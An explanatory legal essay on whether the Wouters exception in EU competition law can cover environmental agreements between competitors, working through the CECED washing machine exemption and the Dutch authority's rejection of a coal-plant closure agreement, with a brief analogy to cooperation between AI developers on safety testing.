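# Sustainability agreements, the Wouters judgment and cooperation on AI safety in EU competition law

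## Article 101 and the Wouters judgment

European Union competition law forbids competing firms to make agreements that restrict competition between them. The usual reason is that such agreements harm buyers by raising prices, reducing output and leaving firms little reason to improve their products. But some agreements have a purpose that is largely unrelated to buyers. Firms may agree to stop polluting a river, or a profession may bind its members to rules of conduct that make their services more expensive. May competitors agree to restrict competition if the public gains something other than lower prices or better products?

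The leading case is *Wouters v Algemene Raad van de Nederlandse Orde van Advocaten* (2002). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has final authority over the meaning of EU law, let the Dutch Bar keep a rule that restricted competition, because the rule served the proper practice of law. Scholars have argued for over a decade about whether this reasoning also covers agreements to protect the environment. The European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition authority, has refused to apply it to such agreements.

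### The prohibition and the exemption

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between "undertakings" that may affect trade between member states and have the restriction of competition as their object or effect. An undertaking is any entity that offers goods or services on a market, whatever its legal form. The prohibition also applies to looser coordination between undertakings and to decisions of their associations. The Treaty's examples include price-fixing, market-sharing, and agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The last example covers even a promise not to make a dirtier or riskier product, since that limits production. Under Article 101(2), a prohibited agreement is void.

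Under the words "object or effect", an authority can prove its case in two ways. A restriction by object is an agreement harmful enough by its nature that the authority need not prove its effects on the market. The standard examples, given in the CJEU's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), are agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit production capacity or divide customers. To decide whether another agreement belongs in this class, a court looks at its content, its economic and legal context, and the aims it objectively pursues from the standpoint of competition. If the object is not anticompetitive, the authority must show that the agreement has the actual or potential effect of restricting competition.

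At this stage, the pursuit of legitimate objectives is "not decisive", as the Court held in *Tondela*. The case concerned Portuguese football clubs that had agreed not to hire players who unilaterally terminated their contracts because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The clubs' wish to keep squads stable could count in their favour, because stable squads protect competition on the pitch. The Court contrasted this with aims that may be legitimate but are neutral for competition. Cleaner air seems to be one of these neutral aims.

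Article 101(3) lifts the prohibition from restrictive agreements that meet four conditions, all of them together:

1. The agreement improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. The restrictions are indispensable to achieving these objectives.
4. The firms do not gain the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products.

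Under Regulation 1/2003, which sets the EU's general rules for enforcing Article 101, an authority or claimant alleging an infringement of Article 101(1) must prove it. Firms claiming the exemption in Article 101(3) must prove that their agreement meets all four conditions. When an agreement has a public purpose, the fair-share condition is usually the hardest to prove, because the firms must show that the agreement benefits the buyers of their products enough to make up for what those buyers lose.

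### The lawyers and the accountants

In 1993 the Bar of the Netherlands, to which all Dutch advocates belong, adopted a regulation on partnerships with other professions. It allowed advocates to form partnerships with one another and with members of professions the Bar had accredited. The Bar had accredited notaries, tax consultants and patent agents, and the regulation named accountants as an example of a profession without accreditation.

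In July 1995 the local supervisory boards of the Bar refused two lawyers permission under the rule. J.C.J. Wouters, a partner in Arthur Andersen's tax consultancy, wanted to practise law in Rotterdam under the firm's name. J.W. Savelbergh wanted to join a Price Waterhouse subsidiary that included both tax consultants and accountants. The Amsterdam District Court then held that competition law did not apply because the Bar was a public body with a task in the public interest. On appeal, the Netherlands Council of State referred nine questions to the CJEU.

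The CJEU disagreed with the district court. Lawyers charge fees and bear their own losses, so they are undertakings. Only lawyers sat on the Bar's governing bodies or elected their members, and Dutch law required only that the Bar's regulations serve the "proper practice" of the profession. The Bar was therefore an association of undertakings, and its regulation was a decision to which the prohibition (then Article 85(1)) could apply. If the Dutch state had defined the public-interest criteria itself and kept the final decision on the Bar's rules, those rules would have been state measures, outside the competition rules for firms.

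The Court also found that the ban restricted competition. Because lawyers and accountants have complementary skills, a joint firm could have offered clients a "one-stop shop" for legal, tax and accounting advice, and economies of scale might have lowered the cost. Luxembourg's government argued that the ban instead protected competition by preventing a few very large international firms from taking over the market for legal services. The Court found some merit in this, because five firms then dominated accountancy, and unrestricted partnerships with them could have left clients with fewer law firms to choose from. But a less extreme rule could have dealt with that danger, and the Bar had banned every such partnership, whatever the size of the firms.

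Wouters and his fellow appellants argued that the object of the ban was to restrict competition. They pointed out that the Bar had tightened its rules in 1991, when it faced its first request for a partnership with an accountant. The head of the Bar at the time had compared such a partnership to the marriage of a mouse and an elephant. The Court did not take up the argument about object and based its finding on the ban's adverse effect on competition.

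The Court held that not every decision that restricts the parties' freedom of action falls within the prohibition, and that the Dutch ban did not. It reached this result without turning to the exemption now in Article 101(3). At that time only the Commission could grant that exemption, and the German government had objected that it made no sense for national professional rules to depend on the Commission's approval.

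### The test in four steps

The reasoning in *Wouters* is easiest to follow as a sequence:

1. Look at the overall context in which the association took its decision, or in which the decision has its effects. Here that was Dutch law, which left the Bar to write the profession's rules.
2. Identify the objective and ask whether it is legitimate. The Bar wanted to secure compliance with three duties of Dutch lawyers: to act independently and in the client's sole interest, to avoid conflicts of interest, and to keep professional secrets. These duties protect clients and the sound administration of justice.
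3. Ask whether the restriction is inherent in the pursuit of that objective. Dutch accountants examine a client's books and certify them for outsiders, and no comparable duty of secrecy binds them. A lawyer in the same firm might no longer be able to advise independently and keep the client's secrets, so it is hard to see how the Bar could guard against this without limiting partnerships.
4. Ask whether the restriction is proportionate, that is, whether it goes beyond what the objective requires. Some member states allowed partnerships of lawyers and accountants, but the Court did not treat this as proof that the Dutch ban was excessive.

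The ban passed, and so it fell outside the prohibition altogether.

The fourth step was lenient. The Court asked whether the Bar "could reasonably have considered" the ban necessary, which is much easier to show than that nothing milder would have worked. One obvious milder option was to extend the directives the Bar already had for lawyers in partnership with the accredited professions, which required separate files, separate archives and a register of the documents passed to the other practitioner. The Court quoted these directives among the facts but never considered whether they would have sufficed for accountants too.

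The test is now worded more strictly. In *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026), a dispute over the German football federation's rules for players' agents, the CJEU required that the measure be suited to its objective and that no less restrictive measure achieve it as effectively. The effects on competition must also not be disproportionate to the public interest, in particular by eliminating all competition. The Court also repeated that the exception does not apply to restrictions by object, a limit found in the case law since 2023.

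Four years after *Wouters*, the CJEU applied the same test to the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules in *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006), declining to give "purely sporting" rules a general immunity, as Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* recounts. Two swimmers who had failed a doping test had brought the case. The Court held that the limits on athletes' freedom were inherent in fair competitive sport, but that such rules could be excessive if they defined doping badly or punished it too harshly.

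### How the exception differs from its neighbours

Lawyers often discuss the *Wouters* exception together with ancillary restraints. An ancillary restraint is a restriction that is objectively necessary to a wider cooperation which does not itself restrict competition. Suppose that a baker sells her shop and promises not to open another in the same street for two years. The promise restricts competition, but without it the buyer might pay for customers who then follow the baker to her new shop. Since the sale is lawful, the promise is too. Here a commercial transaction justifies the restriction. In *Wouters* the ban did not support a transaction, and was justified by a public objective instead.

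The line between the *Wouters* exception and the ancillary restraints doctrine is not clear. When the Court held that the Dutch ban did not go beyond what was necessary, it cited a 1994 judgment about a Danish farmers' purchasing cooperative that forbade its members to join rival cooperatives, which is close to a textbook ancillary restraint. *Agreements That Mitigate Climate Change and the Prohibition of Anticompetitive Agreements*, a thesis on Article 101, traces the public-interest exception back to the ancillary restraints cases. According to *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football*, one of the Court's Advocates General, who advise it before judgment, even applied *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* under the name of ancillary restraints. If a restriction has to be ancillary to something, such as the running of a profession or a sport, then manufacturers who only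 agree among themselves to pollute less may find it harder to invoke the exception.

Article 101(3) exempts agreements that are caught by Article 101(1) but have sufficient benefits, whereas an agreement that passes the *Wouters* test never comes under the prohibition. Both routes require the restriction to be necessary, and neither allows the elimination of competition. Only the exemption is in principle open to any agreement, including a restriction by object. Unlike the exemption, the *Wouters* exception does not require consumers to receive a fair share of the benefits. The requirements that the CJEU listed in *ROGON* do not mention benefits to consumers.

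A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Every maker of a wood stain agrees to stop using a solvent that washes into a river. The price of a tin rises from €10 to €11, so buyers, who purchase a million tins a year, pay €1 million more annually. Most of them live far from the river. Cleaner water is worth €5 million a year to the people who live along it, and the few of them who also buy the stain receive €100,000 of that benefit.

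Under Article 101(3), the makers fail if "consumers" means the buyers of wood stain, because buyers lose €1 million and get €100,000 back, and the €4.9 million that goes to everyone else does not count. Under the *Wouters* exception, the buyers' net loss of €900,000 does not by itself defeat the makers' case. The makers would argue that a clean river is a legitimate public objective, that no milder measure would clean it as well, and that a cost of €1 million is proportionate to a gain of €5 million. They might still lose, because an authority could class the agreement as a restriction by object or deny that private manufacturers may invoke the exception for environmental aims.

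In *Wouters* too, the Court never asked whether buyers gained more than they lost. It recognised that clients of Dutch law firms gave up a one-stop shop, new services and perhaps lower fees. It also treated the protection that independent lawyers give clients as part of the objective, but it did not weigh the two against each other. The exception understandably appeals to firms with a public cause, but a competition authority would have reason to be wary of it, because buyers may pay more without any identifiable benefit, and the only safeguards left are necessity and proportionality.

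### Third parties and the first mover

Agreements on the environment tend to resemble the wood-stain case. The harm falls on third parties who neither make nor buy the product, so the market gives the firm little reason to prevent it. A firm that wants to prevent it anyway faces a first-mover disadvantage, because if it alone bears the cost of a cleaner product, rivals selling the dirtier one can undercut it. *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields* (Galli and Santoni, 2026) notes that competition law adds to the problem, since firms risk liability if they coordinate with competitors to phase out a harmful input, but generally not if they undercut greener rivals.

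Going green alone does not always put a firm at a disadvantage. Where firms have to pay for their emissions, competition rewards the cleaner producer, according to *Agreements That Mitigate Climate Change and the Prohibition of Anticompetitive Agreements*. The disadvantage arises when regulation is too weak and buyers care little about sustainability. Firms that plead a first-mover disadvantage therefore have to show that their market meets these conditions.

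AI safety raises the same question. A dangerous model may harm people who never used it. If a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, spends extra months on safety tests, it risks losing customers to a rival that skips them. Developers could remove that risk by agreeing on common tests or agreeing to slow down together, but they would then give up some of the competition that Article 101(1) protects.

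## The washing machine agreement and the arguments over Wouters

In the late 1990s most of Europe's washing machine makers agreed to stop making the models that used the most electricity, even though these tended to be cheaper to buy. This is roughly what the wood-stain makers do in the example above. The Commission exempted the agreement under Article 101(3), two years before the Court decided *Wouters*. Because the Commission recorded the costs and benefits in some detail, the agreement is a good test of whether the *Wouters* exception could cover environmental agreements too.

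### The agreement and its exemption

The European Committee of Domestic Equipment Manufacturers (CECED), a trade association in Brussels, notified the agreement to the Commission in October 1997. According to the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), the Spanish version of the decision, the manufacturers that signed held about 90% of the market in the European Economic Area, and later signatories raised the share to 95%. CECED itself and 14 national trade associations were also parties. The exemption became public in February 2000, according to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000). (The date in the decision's title looks like a slip, since the text cites a regulation of June 1999.)

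The EU's energy label graded washing machines from A, the most efficient, to G. The parties promised to stop producing and importing classes E, F and G after 1997 and class D after 1999, with exceptions for very small machines and a few other types. They also agreed to help cut the average energy use of all the machines they made to 0.24 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of laundry by the end of 2000, to report their sales, and to advise customers on how to use less energy when washing.

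The Commission found that only the phase-out restricted competition. The target for average energy use set no quotas for individual makers, and their sales figures went to an independent notary, who gave competitors only the industry totals. The phase-out, however, stopped the makers from competing across the whole range of energy use, which was one of the features buyers considered. It would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models that existed in 1995, although those models made up only 10–11% of sales in 1997.

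Some makers had already concentrated on the more efficient classes. The agreement assured them that the other parties would not offer less efficient machines, which mattered in a stagnant market where everyone was looking for sales. Such an assurance removes a first-mover disadvantage, but the Commission counted it against the parties and held that the phase-out restricted competition by object.

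Bringing a machine up to class C cost between €6.30 and €60 at the production stage, or 1.2% to 11.5% of the average selling price. The parties estimated that if the average energy consumption of all machines sold fell to 0.23 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, slightly better than their own target, prices would rise by 1–2% in northern Europe but by 8–14% in southern Europe and the United Kingdom, where the inefficient classes had a larger share of the market.

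Under Article 101(3), the Commission first considered how much buyers would save. Lower electricity bills would make up for the higher price within 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often a household washed and what it paid for electricity. Since the average machine lasted 12 years, even a household that needed the full 40 months would then save money for more than eight years.

The Commission then put a value on cleaner air. CECED had estimated how much pollution from power stations the agreement would prevent by 2010, and the Commission had estimates of the cost of avoiding a tonne of each pollutant. The last column of the table shows the product of the two.

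| Pollutant | Reduction by 2010 | Cost per tonne | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 3.5 million tonnes | €41–61 | €144–214 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 17,000 tonnes | €4,000–7,000 | €68–119 million |
| Nitrous oxide | 6,000 tonnes | €3,000–5,000 | €18–30 million |

The total is roughly €230–363 million. The Commission concluded that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying the more efficient machines. It relied on assumptions that it called reasonable but did not set out, so readers cannot verify the result, although they can check the component figures.

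The Commission added that these benefits would give consumers a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing. On that reasoning, the wood-stain makers would also meet the fair-share condition, since the clean river is worth five times what their customers lose. But the Commission did not need this argument to decide the case, because buyers of the washing machines did gain. Its current guidelines also count benefits to society much more narrowly. The Commission applied similar reasoning to two later CECED agreements, on dishwashers and water heaters. European Sources Online reported that the Commission closed its examination of them after finding that the energy savings and environmental benefits outweighed the restrictions.

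### Article 101(1) or Article 101(3)?

Washing machines are an easy case for the exemption because the buyer of an efficient machine saves money on electricity. A cleaner wood stain doesn't save its buyer money, so its makers would rather rely on *Wouters*.

In *The Undue Reliance on Article 101(3) TFEU*, Bellis (2023), a competition lawyer in Brussels, uses the history of the exemption to argue for this route. He recalls that the Commission used to treat almost any limit on a firm's freedom of action as a restriction of competition and then, without much economic analysis, exempt the agreements it approved of. In 2004 national authorities and courts gained the power to apply Article 101(3), and the Commission issued guidelines that recast the four conditions in terms of efficiencies passed on to buyers. He writes that the Commission has not since based any individual decision on Article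 101(3), and that the article has become "in effect a dead letter".

He thinks the efficiency test suits green agreements badly, because a cleaner product often costs more than the one it replaces and the benefit goes largely to people who do not buy it. He considers cutting carbon emissions a non-economic aim, for which *Wouters* would be "a more promising avenue".

Bellis is right that the fair-share condition, as the Commission now reads it, leaves little room for agreements that mostly benefit the public. His point about disuse is weaker, because firms now have to judge for themselves whether their agreements meet Article 101(3) and can rely on it without a Commission decision. It is also doubtful that clean air is a non-economic aim for this purpose. In the CECED case, the Commission put a price on every tonne of pollution and readily accepted the result under Article 101(3). The problem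 seems to be more the Commission's later reading of the exemption than the exemption itself.

One objection to the *Wouters* route is based on the structure of the Treaty. Article 101(3) provides for weighing the benefits of an agreement against the harm to competition, and one of its conditions protects consumers. If firms that cannot meet this condition can argue instead that their agreement falls outside Article 101(1), the condition protects consumers only when firms fail to make that argument. The exception also had a practical justification in 2002 that no longer exists. National courts could not grant exemptions themselves at the time, so they had no other way to uphold a sensible professional rule.

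However, the Court kept using the exception long after national courts gained the power to apply Article 101(3), so it evidently does not see it as a stopgap. Firms that rely on the exception also still bear the burden of proof. In *Tondela* the CJEU held that they must show with convincing arguments and evidence that the agreement meets all its conditions. But the argument about the fair share still holds, and the Court has not really answered it.

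Another objection is that the agreement lacked democratic legitimacy. About a dozen manufacturers decided that households in southern Europe should pay noticeably more for their cheapest washing machines so that everyone could have slightly cleaner air. A parliament might well have made the same choice, but it would have been accountable to those households and could have compensated the poorer ones. The objection is fairly weak in the CECED case because the buyers recovered the extra cost. It is much stronger for agreements where buyers do not, which are the ones firms would most want to defend using *Wouters*.

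### Firms without public authority

If the washing machine agreement was not a restriction by object, so that the Wouters exception was available in principle, could CECED and its members have invoked it?

CECED had no regulatory power, whereas the Dutch Bar made its rule under a statute. One can therefore read *Wouters* as deference to a choice that the Dutch legislature had delegated to the Bar, in which case private firms cannot claim the same treatment merely because they have a good cause. The German Federal Court of Justice had a similar doubt about the German football federation's rules on players' agents, observing that the CJEU had applied the exception only to professional bodies with regulatory powers under the law and to sports bodies governing their own internal affairs.

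The Court of Justice of the European Union replied in *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026), holding that the federation could invoke the exception even though the German government had told the Court that the legislature had never expressly authorised the federation to make such rules. As the Court had explained in *Wouters*, competition law does not apply to rules that a body makes with delegated power and under effective state control, so such a body does not need the exception. A week later the Court likewise treated FIFA, football's world governing body, as an association of undertakings subject to Article 101, as Skadden's *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations’ Governance* (2026) explains.

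So a lack of public authority does not rule out the exception. But a trade association is not much like a football federation. The German federation's rules also affected agents, who are not its members, and the Court accepted this partly because a sports federation may need to make rules for the whole "ecosystem" that it regulates and controls. CECED represented companies that sold washing machines and did not run anything comparable.

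Manufacturers might do better to rely on *Tondela*. The CJEU held there that the exception applies to any conduct by which an association and its members coordinate, whatever its form. It rejected the argument of the Commission and the Portuguese competition authority that the exception covers only rules that amount to a decision by an association. CECED and its members were all parties to the washing machine agreement, so they would seem to qualify.

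In the same judgment, however, when the Court discussed whether the agreement was a restriction by object, it refused to equate something the clubs had devised among themselves with the rules of a sports body, because each firm must decide independently how it will act on the market. A court would probably let manufacturers invoke the exception through their association, but it would have reason to examine their motives more sceptically than those of a body that runs a profession or a sport. It is less certain whether competitors without an association could invoke the exception. The Court's standard formula refers to agreements between undertakings generally, but *Wouters*, *Meca-Medina*, *Tondela* and *ROGON* all involved an association.

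### Environmental protection as a legitimate objective

None of those four cases concerned the environment. The best argument that environmental protection is a legitimate objective is Article 11 TFEU, which requires the EU to integrate environmental protection requirements into the definition and implementation of its policies and activities, in particular with a view to promoting sustainable development. Competition policy is one of those policies. The Court has also accepted the regularity of a football season as a legitimate objective in the public interest, and it would be odd to exclude cleaner air, to which the Treaty gives a special place.

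One can reply that Article 11 tells the EU's institutions to take the environment into account but leaves open under which provision they should do it. The Commission managed to do so in the CECED case under Article 101(3), without finding any exception to the prohibition. (The provision it cited was Article 174 of the old EC Treaty, which set out the aims of environmental policy.)

The Court has also been reluctant to derive exemptions from other policy aims in the Treaty. In *Tondela*, the Portuguese court pointed to Article 165 TFEU, under which the EU promotes sport. The CJEU answered that this article does not exempt sport from the rest of the Treaty or require special treatment for it. Article 11 is worded more strongly, since it applies to every policy, but it contains no exemption either.

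Both arguments can be right. Article 11 is a good reason to treat reducing pollution as a legitimate aim, which few courts would deny anyway, but it does not make any particular agreement necessary or proportionate. The washing machine makers would still have to prove that their agreement was both, which is most of their case.

### Is the restriction inherent and necessary?

The Dutch Bar's ban protected duties that already bound every Dutch lawyer, whereas no law obliged washing machine makers to save electricity. The makers adopted the aim and the restriction in the same agreement, so a critic could say that the restriction is inherent only in their own plan.

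The manufacturers would answer that nobody can take the least efficient machines off the market without ceasing to make them, and that one company's promise to stop achieves little if its rivals take over the sales. This seems a fair answer where the first company to stop really would be at a disadvantage, but it would not justify the rest of a wider agreement. Although a court need not examine every clause separately under *ROGON*, it must test each set of provisions that pursues a distinct objective or has a distinct effect. Manufacturers could not rely on a justified phase-out to defend a clause on, say, advertising budgets.

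Necessity is harder to show. When the Commission examined whether the phase-out was indispensable under Article 101(3), it considered three milder measures and rejected them all:

- The makers could have kept only the industry-wide target for average energy use. But large retailers had the bargaining power to concentrate their orders on the inefficient classes, and the makers might then have missed the target. An additional agreement with the retailers would have been harder to monitor and perhaps more restrictive.
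- They could have relied on information. The energy label already told buyers how much electricity each machine used, but buyers did not take account of the pollution they caused to others.
- They could have used the EU's ecolabel. But that label rewards the best products, and the agreement was meant to remove the worst.

The reasoning about information is only half convincing. If a more efficient machine paid for itself in at most 40 months, buyers had a good financial reason to choose it, whatever they thought about pollution. Some still bought inefficient machines, which suggests that they did not work out the savings or could not afford the higher price at the time. Either way, the label was not enough, which supports the Commission's conclusion, though not quite for the reason it gave.

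The Commission calculated that efficiency would have improved by 20% within eight years without any agreement, if it had continued to improve as it did between 1978 and 1994. With the agreement, this would take four years. The restriction therefore brought the savings forward by only about four years.

The Commission did not discuss legislation as an alternative. The EU clearly could have regulated washing machines, since it had already made rules on their labels, and a legal minimum standard would also have bound the remaining 5% of the market. Whether this made the agreement unnecessary depends on what counts as a less restrictive measure. A law that banned classes D to G would have left buyers with the same choice of machines as the agreement did, or a smaller one. It would have been preferable because a legislature had adopted it, but it would have restricted competition between products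 at least as much.

In *Wouters* the Dutch legislature could also have imposed the ban itself, and the Court did not treat this as a reason to strike down the Bar's rule. If the mere possibility of legislation made a private rule unnecessary, the exception would hardly ever apply. The argument that legislation makes an agreement unnecessary is stronger when a law is already in force or about to be. The makers would then have to explain what their agreement adds.

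The European Commission conceded in its reasoning that power stations could cut these emissions more effectively than washing machine makers could, which may be more dangerous to the makers. Under the test in *ROGON*, no less restrictive measure may be as effective, so a great deal depends on how broadly the court describes the objective. If the objective is cleaner air, filters on power station chimneys would have achieved it better without restricting competition between the makers at all, but filters are irrelevant if the objective is to save electricity in the home. Firms will want to describe the objective narrowly, and an authority will suspect that they chose the description to fit the agreement.

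If the agreement passed the necessity test, it would probably also pass the proportionality test. Its benefits to society were several times its cost, and even the buyers gained overall. The makers still competed on price, brand and technical features, which the distributors said could matter more to buyers than energy use. The technology for the better classes was available to every manufacturer, and new parties could join the agreement. The uneven price rises weigh against proportionality, but the people who paid more would mostly recover the money through lower electricity bills.

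### The bar on restrictions by object

The Commission said the agreement was a restriction by object, but the arguments so far are based on the assumption that it was not. The classification matters far more now than it did in 2000.

On 21 December 2023, the Court held in *European Superleague Company*, and in its judgments on the International Skating Union and the Belgian football club Royal Antwerp, that the *Wouters* exception does not cover restrictions by object. In January 2024 it applied this limit to minimum fees that the Bulgarian Bar had set for lawyers. That case shows how strict the limit is, because the exception arose in a case about a bar association's rules for lawyers.

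The Court explained in a judgment on FIFA in October 2024, and repeated in *Tondela*, that such conduct harms competition, and therefore users and consumers, too much for a court to regard it as justified and proportionate. The most harmful agreements can still qualify for the exemption but not for the exception, evidently because the Court wants consumers to have the protection of the exemption's fair-share condition where the harm is greatest.

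In *ROGON* the Court still cited two judgments, from 2013 and 2017, in which it had accepted that the exception could cover minimum fees in a profession. This does not make the exception available for price-fixing again, because the Court cited them to show that a rule may affect people outside the association, and it repeated that the rule must not have an anticompetitive object.

Bellis published his essay in the same month as the *Superleague* judgment and does not address this limit. The limit considerably weakens his proposal. If the Commission's classification in 2000 was correct, the exception could not apply to the best-known environmental agreement in EU competition law, even if the agreement satisfied the other steps.

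A court today might not classify the phase-out in the same way. As Bellis describes, the Commission still found restrictions rather easily when it decided the case. The Court now reads "object" strictly. In *Tondela* it required a "manifest anticompetitive rationale" for agreements other than the classic cartels, and called for a more thorough examination of their context. A minimum standard for energy use is not a classic cartel, since the makers did not fix prices or share out customers. The Commission also accepted that the agreement did not directly reduce output, because better machines would replace the ones withdrawn.

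An authority could instead point out that companies with 95% of the market had promised one another not to sell a cheaper kind of product, and that some of them gained because they had already stopped selling it.

The makers could not rely on clean air as a defence at this point, because that aim is neutral for competition. The public purpose of an environmental agreement counts only under the exception, but the exception is available only if the parties first show, without relying on that purpose, that the agreement is not a restriction by object.

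The football clubs in *Tondela* had an easier task, because their wish for stable squads could count as an aim that favours competition. But the CJEU still held that such an agreement is a restriction by object unless its content, aims and context specifically show otherwise, and left the assessment to the Portuguese court. It added that even the pandemic did not in itself justify an exception to Article 101(1), so the urgency of climate change presumably would not either.

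The closest argument available to the washing machine makers relies on the Commission's suggestion that a minimum standard for energy use might increase competition over other features and even lower the price of class A and B machines. This support is weak, because the Commission said only that it could not exclude this.

In its latest judgment, in a case that two German football agents brought against FIFA's rules, the Court left most of the classification to the national court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-209/23* (2026), a press release on the case, identifies one rule as apparently incompatible with Article 101 in any event. Under that rule, agents could approach a player who had an exclusive contract with another agent only in the last two months of that contract, while the existing agent could renegotiate at any time. The Court considered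 that this gave the existing agent an undue advantage. An environmental standard that favoured established manufacturers over newcomers would be open to the same criticism.

FIFA had also capped the agents' fees. According to White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal for sporting disputes, had found in a separate challenge that the cap was a restriction by effect only and had upheld it under *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*. If a fee cap can be classified that way, an energy efficiency standard might be too. But an arbitral award about football gives a manufacturer little to rely on, and the CJEU has left the matter to the court in Mainz.

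### Environmental agreements that could still qualify

Many useful agreements do not need the exception. CECED's industry-wide target, its sales reports and its advice to customers were all allowed without one. Competitors who take only measures like these have little reason to argue about *Wouters*.

Agreements to add a common environmental surcharge to prices, divide up customers or shut down production capacity are at the other extreme, and resemble the Court's standard examples of restrictions by object. However good the cause, the parties would almost certainly have to rely on Article 101(3) and prove that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.

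The exception is most likely to apply to rules that restrict competition only as a by-product. Suppose an association of paint manufacturers requires its members to send their waste solvents only to treatment plants that pass an independent environmental audit. Some plants lose business and members pay somewhat more for disposal, but each member remains free to choose among the approved plants and to set its own prices and output. After *ROGON*, it does not matter that the association has no public powers or that the rule affects non-members. The association would still have to show that no less restrictive rule would protect the environment equally well, and that the audit does not simply keep new treatment plants out.

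Phase-outs such as CECED's fall between these groups, and it is uncertain how the Court would treat one. The chances are better if the product has a small market share and good substitutes, if the parties keep competing on price and everything else, and if they act through an association that is open to newcomers. They are worse if buyers simply lose a cheap option. An agreement like CECED's, where the buyers recover their money, can still qualify for exemption under Article 101(3), so the firms that most need *Wouters* are those whose customers pay for a benefit that goes to others. The Commission's finding of a restriction by object in the CECED case is a serious obstacle for these firms that no judgment has yet removed.

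## Dutch coal plants and chicken meat: two agreements that failed

In 2013 and 2015 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the Dutch competition authority, published its view of two agreements. Four electricity producers wanted to close five old coal plants together, and the Dutch supermarkets wanted to stop selling the cheapest kind of chicken. Neither agreement offered buyers a saving like the lower electricity bills that repaid people who bought efficient washing machines. ACM concluded that neither qualified for exemption under Article 101(3) or the matching provision of Dutch law. Both opinions were informal and non-binding, but ACM published its calculations, which show exactly where each agreement fell short.

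### The five coal plants

The closures were part of the Energy Agreement, which employers, unions, environmental groups and the Dutch government signed in September 2013. The producers had worked out the plan within their trade association, Energie-Nederland, which then asked ACM to assess it. ACM replied the same month in its *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt met betrekking tot de voorgenomen*.

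The five plants had a combined capacity of about 2,700 megawatts, roughly 10% of the Dutch total. Three would close at the start of 2016 and two in July 2017. More expensive plants would then have to run more often, which would raise the wholesale price. The producers objected that they held only 7% of a market covering north-western Europe, that the Netherlands had far more generating capacity than it needed, and that their plants earned little. ACM answered that it still treated electricity generation as a national market, and that it had calculated a price rise despite the spare capacity. It thought the agreement probably fell under Article 101(1), so it considered whether the exemption applied.

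ACM had the research institute ECN estimate the effects with the model the parties had used for the whole Energy Agreement. ACM valued cleaner air using shadow prices, which are estimates of what it is worth to avoid a kilogram of pollution that has no market price. The Netherlands had national ceilings for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, so their shadow price was the cost of other measures that the country could now skip. Fine particles had no ceiling, so their shadow price reflected the damage to health. The table gives the yearly averages for 2016 to 2021.

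| Item | Change per year | Shadow price | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | wholesale price up 0.9% | – | −€75 million |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1,500 tonnes less | €9.40 per kg | +€14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2,000 tonnes less | €5.40 per kg | +€10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 100 tonnes less | €44.30 per kg | +€4.4 million |
| Carbon dioxide | 4.7 million tonnes less | none | 0 |
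| Balance | | | about −€45 million |

ACM rounded the benefits to €30 million a year. Over the six years, electricity users would pay €450 million more and receive cleaner air worth €180 million. ECN expected no further reduction in emissions after 2021, because the plants would have closed by then anyway for commercial reasons.

The producers claimed further benefits. They said they would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead, and their consultants, Ecorys, calculated that higher electricity prices would save the government €18 million a year in subsidies for wind and solar power. ACM found no direct causal link between the closures and these savings. With the €18 million included, electricity users would still have lost €27 million a year. The producers also disputed the fuel prices, the shadow prices and the assumed closing dates. ACM accepted that such projections are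 uncertain, but it would not give the producers the benefit of the doubt because they had to prove that they met the conditions.

### Why the carbon counted for nothing

The reduction in carbon dioxide is by far the largest in the table, but it has no value there. Power stations in the EU need an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU caps the number of allowances. If five Dutch plants close, their owners need 4.7 million fewer allowances a year. The price of allowances falls a little, and a steelworks or power station elsewhere in Europe uses the ones the Dutch plants no longer need, so total emissions do not change. Firms elsewhere save some money on cutting their own emissions, but ACM gave this little weight because the savings would be spread over the whole trading area and hardly any would reach Dutch electricity users.

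This decided the outcome, because a value of just under €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide would have closed the €45 million gap. When the Commission exempted the washing machine agreement, it used €41–61 a tonne. At those values, the carbon reductions alone would have been worth €193–287 million a year, several times the cost to electricity users. But the EU had no emissions trading at the time of that decision, so any cut in a power station's emissions reduced total emissions by the same amount.

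ACM's reasoning seems sound as long as the cap is fixed. Energie-Nederland argued that a lower allowance price might lead the EU to issue fewer allowances in the next trading period, in which case some of the reduction would have been real. ACM considered this too uncertain to count. The same closures could deserve a different valuation under a trading system that withdraws unused allowances.

The national ceilings for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide raise a similar problem, since the Netherlands could respond to the closures by cutting these emissions less elsewhere, leaving the air no cleaner. ACM still counted the reductions, because the Dutch would at least save the cost of the other measures. Under a cap, the benefit can therefore be a saving instead of cleaner air, but the saving counts only if it reaches the buyers of the product. ACM was fairly generous in treating a saving for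 Dutch society as a saving for electricity users. The two groups are nearly the same because almost everyone buys electricity, but they would differ for a product such as wood stain, which fewer people buy.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

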